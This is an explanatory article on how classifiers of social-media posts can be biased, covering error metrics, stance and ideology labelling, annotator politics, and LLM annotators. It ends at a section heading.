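# Social and Political Bias in Automated Classifiers of Social-Media Posts

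## What the classifiers do and four meanings of "bias"

An automated classifier of social-media posts is a program that assigns a text or an account a label from a fixed list, such as hateful or harmless, for or against a policy, or left or right. Social scientists use classifiers to code collections of posts too large for human readers, and platforms use them to decide which posts stay up. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cited an Axios report that AI already did half of the content review at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Meta was aiming for more than 90% for some formats by the end of the year.

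Researchers and platforms both face complaints that the labels are biased. "Biased" can refer to at least four different faults, and a classifier can have one without the others.

### One post, two labels

Take an invented post: "They cut the night bus again. Everyone who voted for this is trash. Vote them out."

Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether people in the suburbs oppose the cut more than people in the centre. The work starts with a codebook, which defines each label and settles borderline cases. Annotators use it to label a few hundred posts by hand, and their majority vote on each post becomes its reference label, the answer that counts as correct. A classifier then labels the remaining hundred thousand. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to keep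 some reference labels out of the training examples and the prompt, so that a final comparison gives a fair estimate of the classifier's error rate. The classifier labels the bus post "against". The post becomes one row in a spreadsheet, and a regression relates the labels to where the people who posted live.

The same post also lands in a moderation queue, perhaps because someone reported it, and a classifier assesses whether it breaks the platform's rules. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a set-up in which a program joins an instruction, the written policy and the post into one input, and the model returns a label, a probability and a written rationale. Suppose the policy forbids attacks on people for their race or religion but allows insults to politicians. The correct label is then "harmless", and a decent classifier might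 put the probability of a violation at 0.2. The platform must then decide how to act on that probability. It might remove everything above 0.9, leave up everything below 0.5 and send the rest to a human reviewer. Meta (2026) plans to keep people on the riskiest decisions, including appeals from users whose accounts it has disabled.

A wrong label in the study disappears into an average. In the queue it takes somebody's post down, and that person notices.

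### Three kinds of classifier

The oldest kind of classifier learns from labelled tweets alone. A researcher converts each tweet into a list of features, in the simplest case a count of each word. A training procedure then finds the word weights that best reproduce the annotators' labels. In logistic regression, a standard method, the program adds up the weights of the words in a post and converts the sum *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose "trash" weighs 1.5, "bus" weighs −0.5, every post starts from −2, and no other word counts. The bus post then has *s* = −1 and a 27% probability of being hateful. "Nobody here is trash, least of all the bus drivers" gets the same probability because the sum ignores word order.

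Such a model depends on its training data, and the way people collect that data distorts it. Harmful content makes up no more than 3% of tweets, according to *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a survey by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022). Annotators given a random sample would read mostly harmless posts, so dataset builders search for known hate words and heated topics instead. As a result, innocent words can become associated with the hateful label.

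Fine-tuned language models arrived at the end of the 2010s. A model such as Google's BERT first trains on a huge body of unlabelled text by predicting missing words, and so learns much about how words are used in context. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled posts and adjusts the model's internal parameters to the task. One such task is classifying stance, meaning whether a text is for or against some target. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) recounts the gain on P-Stance, a set of 21,574 tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. BERTweet, a model first trained on tweets, reached a macro-F1 of 80.5 (a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly included posts, averaged over the labels). It beat a fine-tuned BERT, which reached 76.5, and every older type of network in the comparison.

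Large language models (LLMs), general text models that follow instructions in ordinary words, need no labelled examples. *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (2026) defines this "zero-shot" use as performing a task without updating the model's parameters for it. One prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) begins "You are an expert content moderator for a social media platform", then gives the policy, some posts with past decisions, and the format for the answer. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, point out that when the rules change, a trained classifier may need newly labelled data, while an LLM can take the new policy in its prompt. Fang and colleagues warn that an LLM produces the most probable continuation of its prompt, which may not be the correct label, and that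 small changes in wording can change the answer.

LLMs have not made the older kinds of classifier obsolete. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 LLMs, including Claude Fable 5.1 and three GPT-5.6 models, on tasks for which Ziems and colleagues had published fine-tuned results in 2023. On 9 of the 17 tasks, the best zero-shot LLM scored below the 2023 RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT. For implicit hate speech, the fine-tuned model scored 62.5 points and the best LLM 59.7. The LLMs were far better at classifying stance, with 75.8 points against 36.1. The comparison slightly favours the LLMs, because Ibrahim and Zaki picked the best one for each task after seeing the scores.

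They also tested a new variant, the "decision model", which takes a written question and a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer instead of free text. Jev, the first commercial decision model, labelled all 7,977 test items for $0.21, while Fable 5.1 cost $63. Jev did worse than the best LLM on 14 of 15 tasks.

### Counting the errors

The errors of any kind of classifier fit in a table with two rows and two columns. The example below uses 100 invented posts, 20 of them hateful according to the reference labels.

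| | Labelled hateful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly hateful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Truly harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless posts that the classifier labels hateful, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The *false negative rate* is the share of hateful posts that it misses, 4 of 20, or 20%. *Precision* is the share of posts labelled hateful that are hateful, 16 of 24, or 67%. *Prevalence* is the true share of hateful posts in the set, 20 of 100, or 20%.

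The same classifier's precision changes with the prevalence of hateful tweets. If 3% of 1,000 tweets are hateful, this classifier catches 24 of the 30 hateful tweets and wrongly flags 97 of the 970 harmless ones. Its precision falls from 67% to 20%, so four out of five flagged tweets are harmless. Accuracy is also a poor guide here, since a program that never flags anything would be right 97% of the time.

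Platforms' published error rates also depend on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrong removals at about one in ten of everything removed, and at less than one in a thousand of everything posted. Both figures count the same mistakes, but the first divides them by removals, which gives one minus precision, and the second divides them by all posts, which gives something close to the false positive rate because nearly all posts are within the rules. Meta estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of the content it acted on, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains, so the figure excludes violations that its systems missed. Meta uses "prevalence" to mean the share of views, not of posts, that go to violating content.

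### Four things people call bias

*Unequal outcomes*, the easiest kind of bias to see, occur when the classifier labels a larger share of one group's posts hateful. Suppose fans of two football clubs, Rovers and Albion, write 100 posts each. After Rovers lose a derby, 30 of their fans' posts are abusive, compared with 10 from Albion fans. The classifier from the table has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% for both groups. It flags 31 posts from Rovers fans (24 abusive and 7 harmless) and 17 from Albion fans (8 abusive and 9 harmless). Rovers fans have nearly twice as many posts flagged, although the error rates are identical. This can happen even if the classifier gives no weight to club names, and as a list of word weights it can't express political opinions. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (2019) uses "outcome disparity" more narrowly,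 for a gap between predicted and true labels that varies systematically with a human attribute such as gender. By that definition, a perfect classifier would show no disparity, even though it would flag 30 posts from Rovers fans and 10 from Albion fans.

*Unequal errors* can occur even when outcomes are equal. Suppose each set of fans writes 20 abusive posts and the classifier flags 20 posts from each. All 20 flagged Rovers posts are abusive, but only 10 of the flagged Albion posts are. The false positive rate is 0% for Rovers and 12.5% for Albion, and the false negative rate is 0% for Rovers and 50% for Albion. Counting only removals would miss this difference, which *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* calls an "error disparity" (formal fairness criteria differ on which error rates should match). The disparity can arise even if the classifier uses no improper cue. For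 example, Albion fans might mostly write replies, whose meaning depends on an earlier message that the classifier never receives.

*Reliance on a cue that should not matter* concerns how the classifier arrives at its label. Suppose 20% of all training posts are hateful, but 60% of those containing the word "referee" are, because the dataset builders collected them from angry match threads. A classifier trained on these posts may flag "The referee was excellent tonight". If Rovers and Albion fans mention referees equally often and in the same ways, outcomes and error rates match between the groups even though the classifier relies on the wrong cue. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) counts a word as biased in this sense when the labels of texts that contain it differ strongly from the labels overall. That test would also pick out insults, which should count towards the label,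 so someone still has to judge which cues are legitimate.

*Stated political opinions* are an issue only for models that can answer questions. An LLM asked whether the state should tax wealth more heavily may take the same side every time. Ibrahim and Zaki cite evaluations that found measurable ideological slant in LLMs. Yet a model with such a slant, given a precise policy on hateful posts, could apply it to left-wing and right-wing authors with the same error rates. A list of word weights can't state opinions, but it can still mislabel one party's supporters more often. Only experiments can show how far a model's opinions affect its labels. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) set out to trace political bias from training text to the finished classifier.

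### Why the difference matters

A researcher may want to measure unequal outcomes. If a study asks which club's fans are more abusive after a derby, and the true rates are 30% and 10%, "correcting" the gap would remove the finding. Even with equal error rates for both groups, the classifier reported 31% and 17%, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 14. Unequal error rates are worse because they can produce a gap where none exists.

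Fang and colleagues distinguish random error, which scatters labels in no particular direction, from systematic error, which shifts them in one direction. In their example from education research, an LLM scored ten students' study goals for specificity on a scale from 0 to 2. Its score was one point above the expert's in seven cases and never below. The model's explanations showed that it was also giving credit for goals being measurable, which the prompt had not ruled out. Further revisions of the prompt raised agreement from 0.222 to 0.894, where 1 is perfect. If the scores had been inflated for only one group of students, a regression would have shown a difference between the groups.

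A platform-wide average can hide differences between groups of users. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook. Precision could be 91% for everybody, or it could be 93% for users whose posts make up nine-tenths of removals and 73% for the rest. The remedy for a difference between groups depends on its cause. A platform that finds too many false positives among speakers of one dialect can raise the threshold for removal, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) points out that this also leaves those speakers with less protection from abuse. If a stray cue causes the errors, it is better to change the training data or the instructions. If the groups post different amounts of abuse, there may be nothing in the classifier to fix.

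Users are in the worst position to tell these cases apart. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reported that Meta employees had complained to the Guardian that the company's new AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average, and that claims of enforcement by political affiliation are baseless. The 13% figure does not support that denial, since a system can make fewer mistakes overall and still make more of them on one side's posts. A user's own wrongly removed post does not refute the denial either, because it is only one error and the user cannot see how many of the other side's posts were wrongly removed.

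## What a stance or ideology label measures

*Stance* is a position for, against or neutral towards a *target*, the person, policy or issue that the researcher names in advance. The classifier labelled the post about the night bus "against" because the researcher had asked about the cut. If the researcher had asked about night buses, the correct label would have been "for". *Sentiment* is the positive or negative tone of the language, and the bus post is negative whichever target the researcher picks. *Ideology* is a broader outlook that shapes opinions on many issues, and researchers usually record it as a place between left and right. The bus post gives no hint of ideology, since people on either side might want the bus back. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) describes ideology as stable and not tied to any one target, while stance concerns a particular target and varies from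 person to person.

### Hard cases

An angry post can favour a policy, as in "How many more cyclists have to die before these cowards build the bike lane?" A post expressing grief can also leave its stance unclear. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* describes a message mourning dead civilians, which is negative in tone and could express support for Palestine or sorrow for Israeli hostages. Praise for one politician can signal opposition to another. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, cite a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican line-up. Its author is probably against Donald Trump, whom the tweet never mentions.

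Mohammad and colleagues had annotators label more than 4,000 tweets for both stance and sentiment to measure how well sentiment alone predicts stance. They used the human sentiment labels in place of a flawless sentiment classifier and, for each target, matched "positive" and "negative" to "for" and "against" in whichever way worked best. This scored 53.1 out of 100, averaged over five targets that included atheism and Hillary Clinton. That was better than giving every tweet the most common stance label for its target, which scored 40.1, but worse than a simple word-based classifier trained on the stance labels, which scored 58.0.

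Sarcasm can leave the reference label itself in doubt. One tweet in the same dataset complains about laws that would give both parents paid leave, asks "WHEN WILL THIS MADNESS STOP" and ends with the hashtag #feminismiscruelty. The reference label is "against" feminism, but a fine-tuned RoBERTa classified the tweet as "for". Chatterjee and Bauer (2026), in *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, count this as an error and consider the position of the tweet's author apparent to a reader. But paid leave is an odd thing to call cruel, so a reader could take the outrage as a parody of anti-feminists, in which case RoBERTa's label would be correct.

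Whether a quoted view counts as the poster's own depends on the codebook. Suppose someone shares the headline "Mayor: congestion charge is theft" without comment. Mohammad and colleagues told annotators that if they could not infer the tweeter's own stance, they should assume that a tweeter who echoes somebody else's view shares it. Under that rule, this post is "against" the charge. The prompt for labelling the ideology of news articles in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) tells the model not to classify views that the author merely quotes. Under a similar rule, the post would have no stance because the mayor's opinion would not count.

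Many posts have no discernible stance, which is different from being neutral. An author who writes that Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses is neutral, while one who writes only that Clinton is speaking in Ohio tonight may have any opinion of her. Annotators marked fewer than 1% of the tweets as neutral, so Mohammad and colleagues merged them with the unclear ones under the label "neither". A chart that presents "neither" as the moderate middle would therefore mostly show people whose views are unknown. Annotators also find it hardest to decide whether a post has a stance at all. In *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a set of Arabic tweets, all three annotators agreed on 63% of the stance labels, and two-thirds of the disagreements were over this question.

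### One label for a mixed attitude

A person might post that climate change is real but that a carbon tax would wreck the economy. For the target "Climate Change Is a Real Concern", one of the five in the 2016 dataset, an annotator who gives most weight to the science will label the post "for", and one who gives most weight to the policy will label it "against". Zhang (2026), in *Stance Labels Fail When They Matter Most*, calls this the *projection problem*. Annotators may all understand the post the same way, but each has to reduce several opinions to one label, and they do so differently. Taking the majority label then treats the minority's answers as mistakes.

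If Zhang is right, annotators should agree on a label when all of an author's opinions on the subject point the same way, because any weighting then gives the same label. When the opinions conflict, annotators should agree much less on the label but still agree on each separate opinion. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, tested this on 60 climate tweets. GPT-4o had matched the reference label on 30 of them ("easy") and missed it on the other 30 ("hard"). Three graduate students gave each tweet an ordinary stance label and scored it from −2 to +2 on four dimensions: whether the author accepts the science, thinks the consequences are severe, supports mandatory measures and treats the matter as urgent. They could mark a dimension as not addressed.

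The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| | Stance label | Average of four dimensions | Policy dimension alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tweets | 0.307 | 0.082 | 0.256 |
| Hard tweets | 0.085 | 0.334 | 0.572 |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the test is weak. Zhang used GPT-4o's mistakes as a proxy for mixed attitudes, and concedes that sarcasm could cause them too. The comparison also favours the dimensions over the label. If one student scores a tweet on policy and another marks policy as not addressed, the calculation leaves out the second answer, but "against" versus "neither" counts as a full disagreement on the label. The students also agreed poorly on the label even for easy tweets.

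The carbon-tax example is convincing even without the experiment, though, and it bears on published accuracy figures. Mohammad and colleagues set aside the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of annotators agreed. Zhang suspects that many of these expressed mixed attitudes. If so, classifiers are scored on this dataset using the posts that best fit a single label. The problem is probably worse for a target like climate change, which combines a scientific finding with a set of policies, than for a politician, of whom opinions mostly range from favorable to unfavorable.

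### The text and its author

Mohammad and colleagues asked annotators about the tweeter's stance but showed them only the tweet. Such labels measure what *DimStance* (2026) calls *perceived* stance, which may differ from what the tweeter believes. Researchers have to ask the tweeters to find out how often the two differ.

Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, compared stance labels on people's tweets with the same people's survey answers. They used a large US survey that ran in waves from April 2020 and invited respondents to give their Twitter handles. The targets were Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and Covid-19 vaccines. The researchers converted the survey answers into "pro", "anti" and "neutral", counting a Biden voter as anti-Trump and someone "extremely unlikely" to get vaccinated as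 anti-vaccine. They sampled users from each of the three groups, aiming for equal numbers, and took one tweet per user for each target. Five of the researchers labelled the resulting 1,372 tweets from 1,129 people. Two of them labelled each tweet and rated their confidence, and a third settled disagreements.

The annotators agreed well when at least one of the pair was very confident. Neither was very confident about 61% of the tweets on lockdowns, and alpha for those tweets was only 0.40. For the comparison with the survey, the researchers dropped every tweet on which either annotator was "not at all" confident.

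Recall here is the share of people with a given survey stance whose tweet received the same label. It was high for people who opposed Trump, supported masks or supported vaccines, and for both sides on lockdowns. Precision, the share of people with a given label whose survey answer matched it, varied more. With neutral answers left out, it was above 90% for the labels pro-Trump, anti-mask, anti-vaccine and anti-lockdown. But around 30% of the people labelled pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite survey answer, as had around 25% of those labelled anti-Trump. The annotators identified almost none of the people whose survey answers counted as neutral.

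The 30% figure partly reflects the sampling. The researchers sought equal numbers of anti-vaccine and pro-vaccine respondents, but 14% were anti-vaccine and 43% were pro-vaccine. In a random sample of users, a smaller share of the pro-vaccine labels would go to vaccine opponents.

Joseph and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the passage of time, a difference in what the two methods measure, and error. Most of the survey answers on masks date from May and June 2020, while most of the tweets came from July onwards. Many of the vaccine tweets were about getting vaccinated, and some of the people who posted them had apparently been reluctant when surveyed. But changes of mind can't explain all the mismatches. Whatever the interval, two survey answers from the same person agreed substantially more often than a survey answer and a tweet the same length of time apart.

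The methods also measure different *constructs*, meaning the things their labels are meant to capture. Annotators judge an attitude that someone chose to express in public, while survey researchers record the attitude that respondents report when asked. About 6% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling, mostly because parents were exhausted by it, and many of those parents supported lockdowns. Where tweets and survey answers clashed, the label from the tweet was consistently more liberal. Twitter users leaned left at the time, and Joseph and colleagues suggest that this may have influenced which views people were willing to post.

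Finally, both the annotations and the survey data contain errors. Annotators guessed from thin evidence, and some respondents may have given a handle that wasn't theirs. The survey coding also counted respondents who were "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated as neutral, which probably explains some of the neutrals that the annotators missed. Joseph and colleagues also think people seldom tweet about a subject until they have made up their minds.

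### From posts to a person

Researchers often label a person by combining the labels of that person's posts. If each label has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority label over five posts is right 94% of the time. But a classifier that misses a user's sarcasm once will probably miss it in all five posts, and then the majority label is no more accurate than the label of a single post. Adding more posts also can't reveal an opinion that the person never posts.

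The rule for combining the labels on a person's posts also affects the result. Suppose someone posts ten times about lockdowns, four times against, once in favour and five times without a clear stance. The most common label is "neither", but four of the five posts with a stance are "against". If all four were written during one difficult week of homeschooling, the author may still support lockdowns and say so in a survey. *DimStance* recommends using perceived stance to describe groups, where it tends to track true stance, and advises caution in using it to make decisions about individuals.

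Some researchers instead derive a post's label from its author. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) used party membership as the benchmark for 20,442 tweets about Joe Biden or Donald Trump by members of Congress. Every tweet by the Democrat Nancy Pelosi that mentioned Biden counted as favourable, and every one that mentioned Trump as unfavourable. This takes little work and is usually right for politicians in an election season. But if a Democrat tweets the time of a Trump speech, a classifier that correctly finds no stance is scored as wrong.

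### Placing people and texts on a left-right scale

Ideology labels can come from what people write. Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, built a language model that scores German texts from −1 (left) to 1 (right). With a continuous scale, an analyst can separate conservatives from the far right.

Labels can also come from whom people follow. Barberá (2015), in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, assumed that Twitter users prefer to follow politicians whose views resemble their own. In his model, the probability that user *i* follows political account *j* is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), with

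x = α_j + β_i − γ(θ_i − φ_j)²

Here θ_i is the user's position on the scale and φ_j is the account's. The term α_j allows for the account's popularity, β_i allows for the user's interest in politics, and γ sets how much the distance between the two positions matters. If a hypothetical politician is at position 1, α and β are 0, and γ is 1, a user who is also at 1 has a 50% probability of following the politician, a user at 0 has a 27% probability, and a user at −1 has a 2% probability. Barberá observed only who followed whom and estimated the positions that best explained it.

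The equation doesn't define which end of the scale is left or right, so the predictions would stay the same if every position changed sign. Barberá set the direction by starting the estimation with left-wing politicians at −1 and right-wing ones at +1. The choice of political accounts determines what the scale measures. For members of the US Congress, the estimates correlated at 0.94 (House) and 0.95 (Senate) with positions derived from their votes. Much of that correlation reflects the gap between the parties, since it was only 0.61 among Democrats and 0.55 among Republicans.

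Simpler proxies need no such model. *Practical Guidelines for Ideology Detection Pipelines and Psychosocial Applications* (2022) describes one that averages the political lean of the news sites a user shares and keeps only the sign of the average. On a scale from −3 to 3, users with averages of −0.1 and −2.5 would both be labeled "left". The method assumes that people share what they agree with, so it mislabels someone who posts articles to mock them.

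Applying a scale built on US data to another country assumes that opinions are correlated in the same way there. Barberá notes that economic and social positions are highly correlated in the United States, so one dimension captures most of the differences. In most European countries, political scientists usually need two. His one-dimensional estimates placed Germany's Die Linke and two Dutch parties, the Socialist Party and the right-wing Party for Freedom, closer to the centre than experts did. They also placed Britain's Liberal Democrats in almost the same position as the Conservatives, perhaps because the two were governing together. He estimated each country separately, so a score of 0.5 in Spain does not mean the same thing as 0.5 in the United States. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) deals with the problem by tying positions in the follower network to experts' ratings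 of the parties, both on left and right and on single issues such as anti-Islam rhetoric.

The words that signal a political side also differ between countries. *Expressing One's Identity Online* (2025) found that right-wing users in Italy and France put national mottos in their profiles, such as "Dio, Patria, Famiglia" (God, fatherland, family), which the Fascist regime had adopted. A classifier trained on American profiles would have had little chance to learn that cue. The political centre differs between countries too. The prompt in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* defines ideology by the US political system. This is reasonable for American news, but the same definition might place a German Christian Democrat who defends compulsory health insurance left of centre.

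### What makes a label correct

A label is correct or incorrect only relative to a stated construct. If the construct is what a competent reader would infer from the post, the standard is the annotators' judgment, including any influence from their own politics. If it is what the author believes, the researcher needs the author's own answer, which may be out of date by the time of the post. If it is a position on a left-right scale, the standard is usually an outside record, such as parliamentary votes or experts' ratings of parties, and applies to the country the record comes from. The carbon-tax post has no correct label until someone decides whether the target is the science or the tax. Naming a narrower target would settle that case, but not the sarcastic tweet about paid leave.

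The same classifier can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. A classifier that reproduced every label the annotators gave in the study by Joseph and colleagues would have no errors, and so no bias, when measured against those labels. When measured against the survey, it would place many Trump voters and vaccine sceptics in the opposite camp, and its errors would lean in the liberal direction.

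## Whose judgement sets the correct label

Most reference labels are majority votes, so they depend on who votes and on what the researchers ask. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on 132 publications and ten interviews to describe how teams produce labels. Once a team has a codebook, it recruits and trains annotators, then checks their labels, mostly by calculating how much the annotators agree. If agreement is too low, the team revises the instructions or discards some of the labels. Finally, it decides whether to merge the votes on each post into one label.

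Annotators can disagree for reasons that need different remedies. Take the post about the night bus, which says everyone who voted for the cut is trash. An annotator who skims it may miss the insult, and more training could help. The codebook may not specify whether voters count as a protected group, in which case the team has to add a rule. If the post is a reply, annotators may need to see the earlier message. But two careful annotators with clear instructions and the full thread may still disagree because one thinks political insults do harm and the other thinks they are part of politics. Harvey and colleagues call this last kind of disagreement subjectivity. They also warn that high agreement doesn't make a label valid, since annotators can all misread an instruction in the same way.

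### How a vote becomes a rule

Suppose researchers ask five annotators whether the post "Illegals should go home" is hateful. The three liberals answer yes and the two conservatives answer no, so the reference label is "hateful". If another conservative who answers no replaces one of the liberals, the label becomes "not hateful", although the post and the instructions are the same.

Real groups are less uniform. Suppose that 80% of liberals and 30% of conservatives would call such a post hateful, and that each person votes independently.

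| Panel | Expected share of "hateful" votes | Chance that the majority label is "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 liberals, 1 conservative | 70% | 87% |
| 3 liberals, 2 conservatives | 60% | 72% |
| 2 liberals, 3 conservatives | 50% | 49% |
| 1 liberal, 4 conservatives | 40% | 30% |

Majority voting exaggerates the difference between panels. The most liberal panel in the table votes "hateful" 30 percentage points more often than the most conservative one, but its majority label is "hateful" 57 points more often.

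Training can widen the gap. Suppose 1,000 training posts contain the word "illegals" and have nothing else in common that would help a classifier. Logistic regression will give each of them a probability close to the share labelled hateful, which is 0.87 with the most liberal panel and 0.30 with the most conservative one. If the platform removes every post above 0.5, it will remove all of these posts if the classifier was trained on the liberal panel's labels, and none if it was trained on the conservative panel's. Labelling another 10,000 posts with the same panels wouldn't help, because the panels disagree systematically.

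Outsiders can rarely check for this. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, note that few datasets that publish individual votes describe the annotators who cast them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok, does describe its six annotators. All lived in Germany, and five identified as white. The researchers did not screen them for political orientation and list this as a limitation.

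### Annotators' beliefs and their ratings

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured how much such differences matter among real annotators. They recruited 641 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Of these, 29% were conservative and 59% liberal. Each person rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. The posts came from three categories that did not overlap. Five were anti-Black, such as one asking why there is no white history month. Five were in African American English (AAE), a variety of English spoken by many African Americans and some others. The other five contained swear words but attacked nobody, such as a complaint about mosquito bites.

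The participants also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes. One, based on the Modern Racism Scale, measured "racist beliefs", meaning denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. The table shows how strongly conservatism and racist beliefs correlated with participants' average ratings. A negative number means that participants who were more conservative, or held more racist beliefs, tended to give lower ratings.

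| Posts and rating | Conservatism | Racist beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black, how offensive | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| Anti-Black, how racist | −0.44 | −0.57 |
| AAE, how offensive | not significant | not significant |
| AAE, how racist | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.09 |
| Swearing, how offensive | 0.17 | not significant |

Annotators' racist beliefs account for a third of the variation in how racist they found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the AAE posts (these shares are squared correlations). The larger correlation is partly to be expected, because someone who denies that racial inequality exists will probably agree with a post that plays down anti-Black racism, and people seldom call their own opinions racist. The annotators' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (3.85 against 3.59 out of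 5), and the two groups did not differ significantly on the AAE posts.

A second study was closer to how researchers build datasets. Sap and colleagues took 571 posts from existing collections and had two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rate each one, using 173 annotators in all. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, with regression coefficients of −0.13 and −0.19. Conservatism no longer significantly predicted those ratings, but conservatives now rated AAE posts as both more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21).

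Unlike those in the first study, the AAE posts could also contain swear words and slurs, which may explain the stronger result. Among AAE posts with a reclaimed form of the n-word, the coefficient for conservatism on the racism ratings rose to 0.47. Some of the apparent reaction to dialect may therefore be a reaction to particular words.

Sap and colleagues then tested whether Perspective API, a deployed classifier that scores texts for toxicity, reproduced some annotators' views better than others'. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. It will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who were above average in racist beliefs, and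 at 0.17 with those of annotators below average. This difference just missed significance (p = 0.056). On AAE posts, its scores correlated more strongly with white annotators' racism ratings than with Black annotators' (a difference of 0.08, p = 0.07), and more strongly with women's than with men's (a difference of 0.22, p < 0.001).

Sap and colleagues conclude that the scorer seems to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts. The correlations can't establish that, because they would stay the same if every score were 20 points higher. The correlations do show that the scorer matched neither side's ratings closely. Sap and colleagues call the exercise a pilot, and it used the version of Perspective running around 2021.

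### LLMs in the annotator's seat

An LLM annotator's labels may also be closer to some people's judgement than to others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models from families such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. All had between 4 and 70 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the strongest current models. The study compared the models' ratings with 43,402 ratings by 971 people who reported their gender, age, race and education. Both the models and the people rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets on a five-point scale.

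Averages would have hidden some of the differences. On one comment, two men chose the second-lowest point for offensiveness and two chose the middle. Two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. Both groups have the same average. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions with the score

s = 1 − D/4

where D is the average number of steps by which the ratings in one distribution have to move to produce the other. A perfect match scores 1.

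When not told whom to imitate, most models matched white annotators better than Black or Asian ones. Among models trained to follow instructions, the gap between how well they matched white and Black annotators was 0.047 on average, equivalent to moving 19% of the ratings by one step. The models also matched college-educated people best, but men and women equally well. This pattern may not be universal, since *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that different models were closest to different social groups on one content-moderation dataset.

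Researchers sometimes try to correct for a default with a *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a described person. When Occhipinti and colleagues told the instruction-following models to answer as a Black annotator, the match between the models' offensiveness ratings and those of real Black annotators fell by 0.074. The prompts also exaggerated differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators' ratings were 0.052 above the general average, but the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above the average, but the prompt to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

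Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, examined whether differences between annotator groups' labels depend on whom a post attacks. Their dataset contains 135,556 labels that 8,472 people gave to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. For each pairing of an annotator group with a targeted group, such as men labelling posts that attack gay people, they compared the group's labels with everyone else's. The labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 pairings, or 46%. When the researchers gave Solar, a model with 10.7 billion parameters, each annotator's description and had it label the same posts, the labels differed in only 65 pairings.

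People and the model, Solar, both showed a significant difference in only 36 pairings, and in those the direction of the model's bias did not predict the direction of the human bias. Giorgi and colleagues measured direction using the cases where a group and the other annotators disagreed. They took the share in which the group chose the more hateful label and subtracted the share in which it chose the less hateful one. Men labelling posts about gay people scored 0.74, meaning that they chose the more hateful label in 87% of disagreements. Solar, taking the role of men, scored 0.89. But this close match was an exception, and across the 36 pairings the correlation between human and model scores was −0.105. Three other small models did no better.

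Solar's smaller number of differences does not make it less biased. A model that ignores the persona will give the same label every time, and that label may still suit one group better than another. A majority vote among several LLMs would not necessarily help either, because it would preserve any bias that most of them share. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, found that 18 of 19 models rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people.

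### One written rule or several opinions

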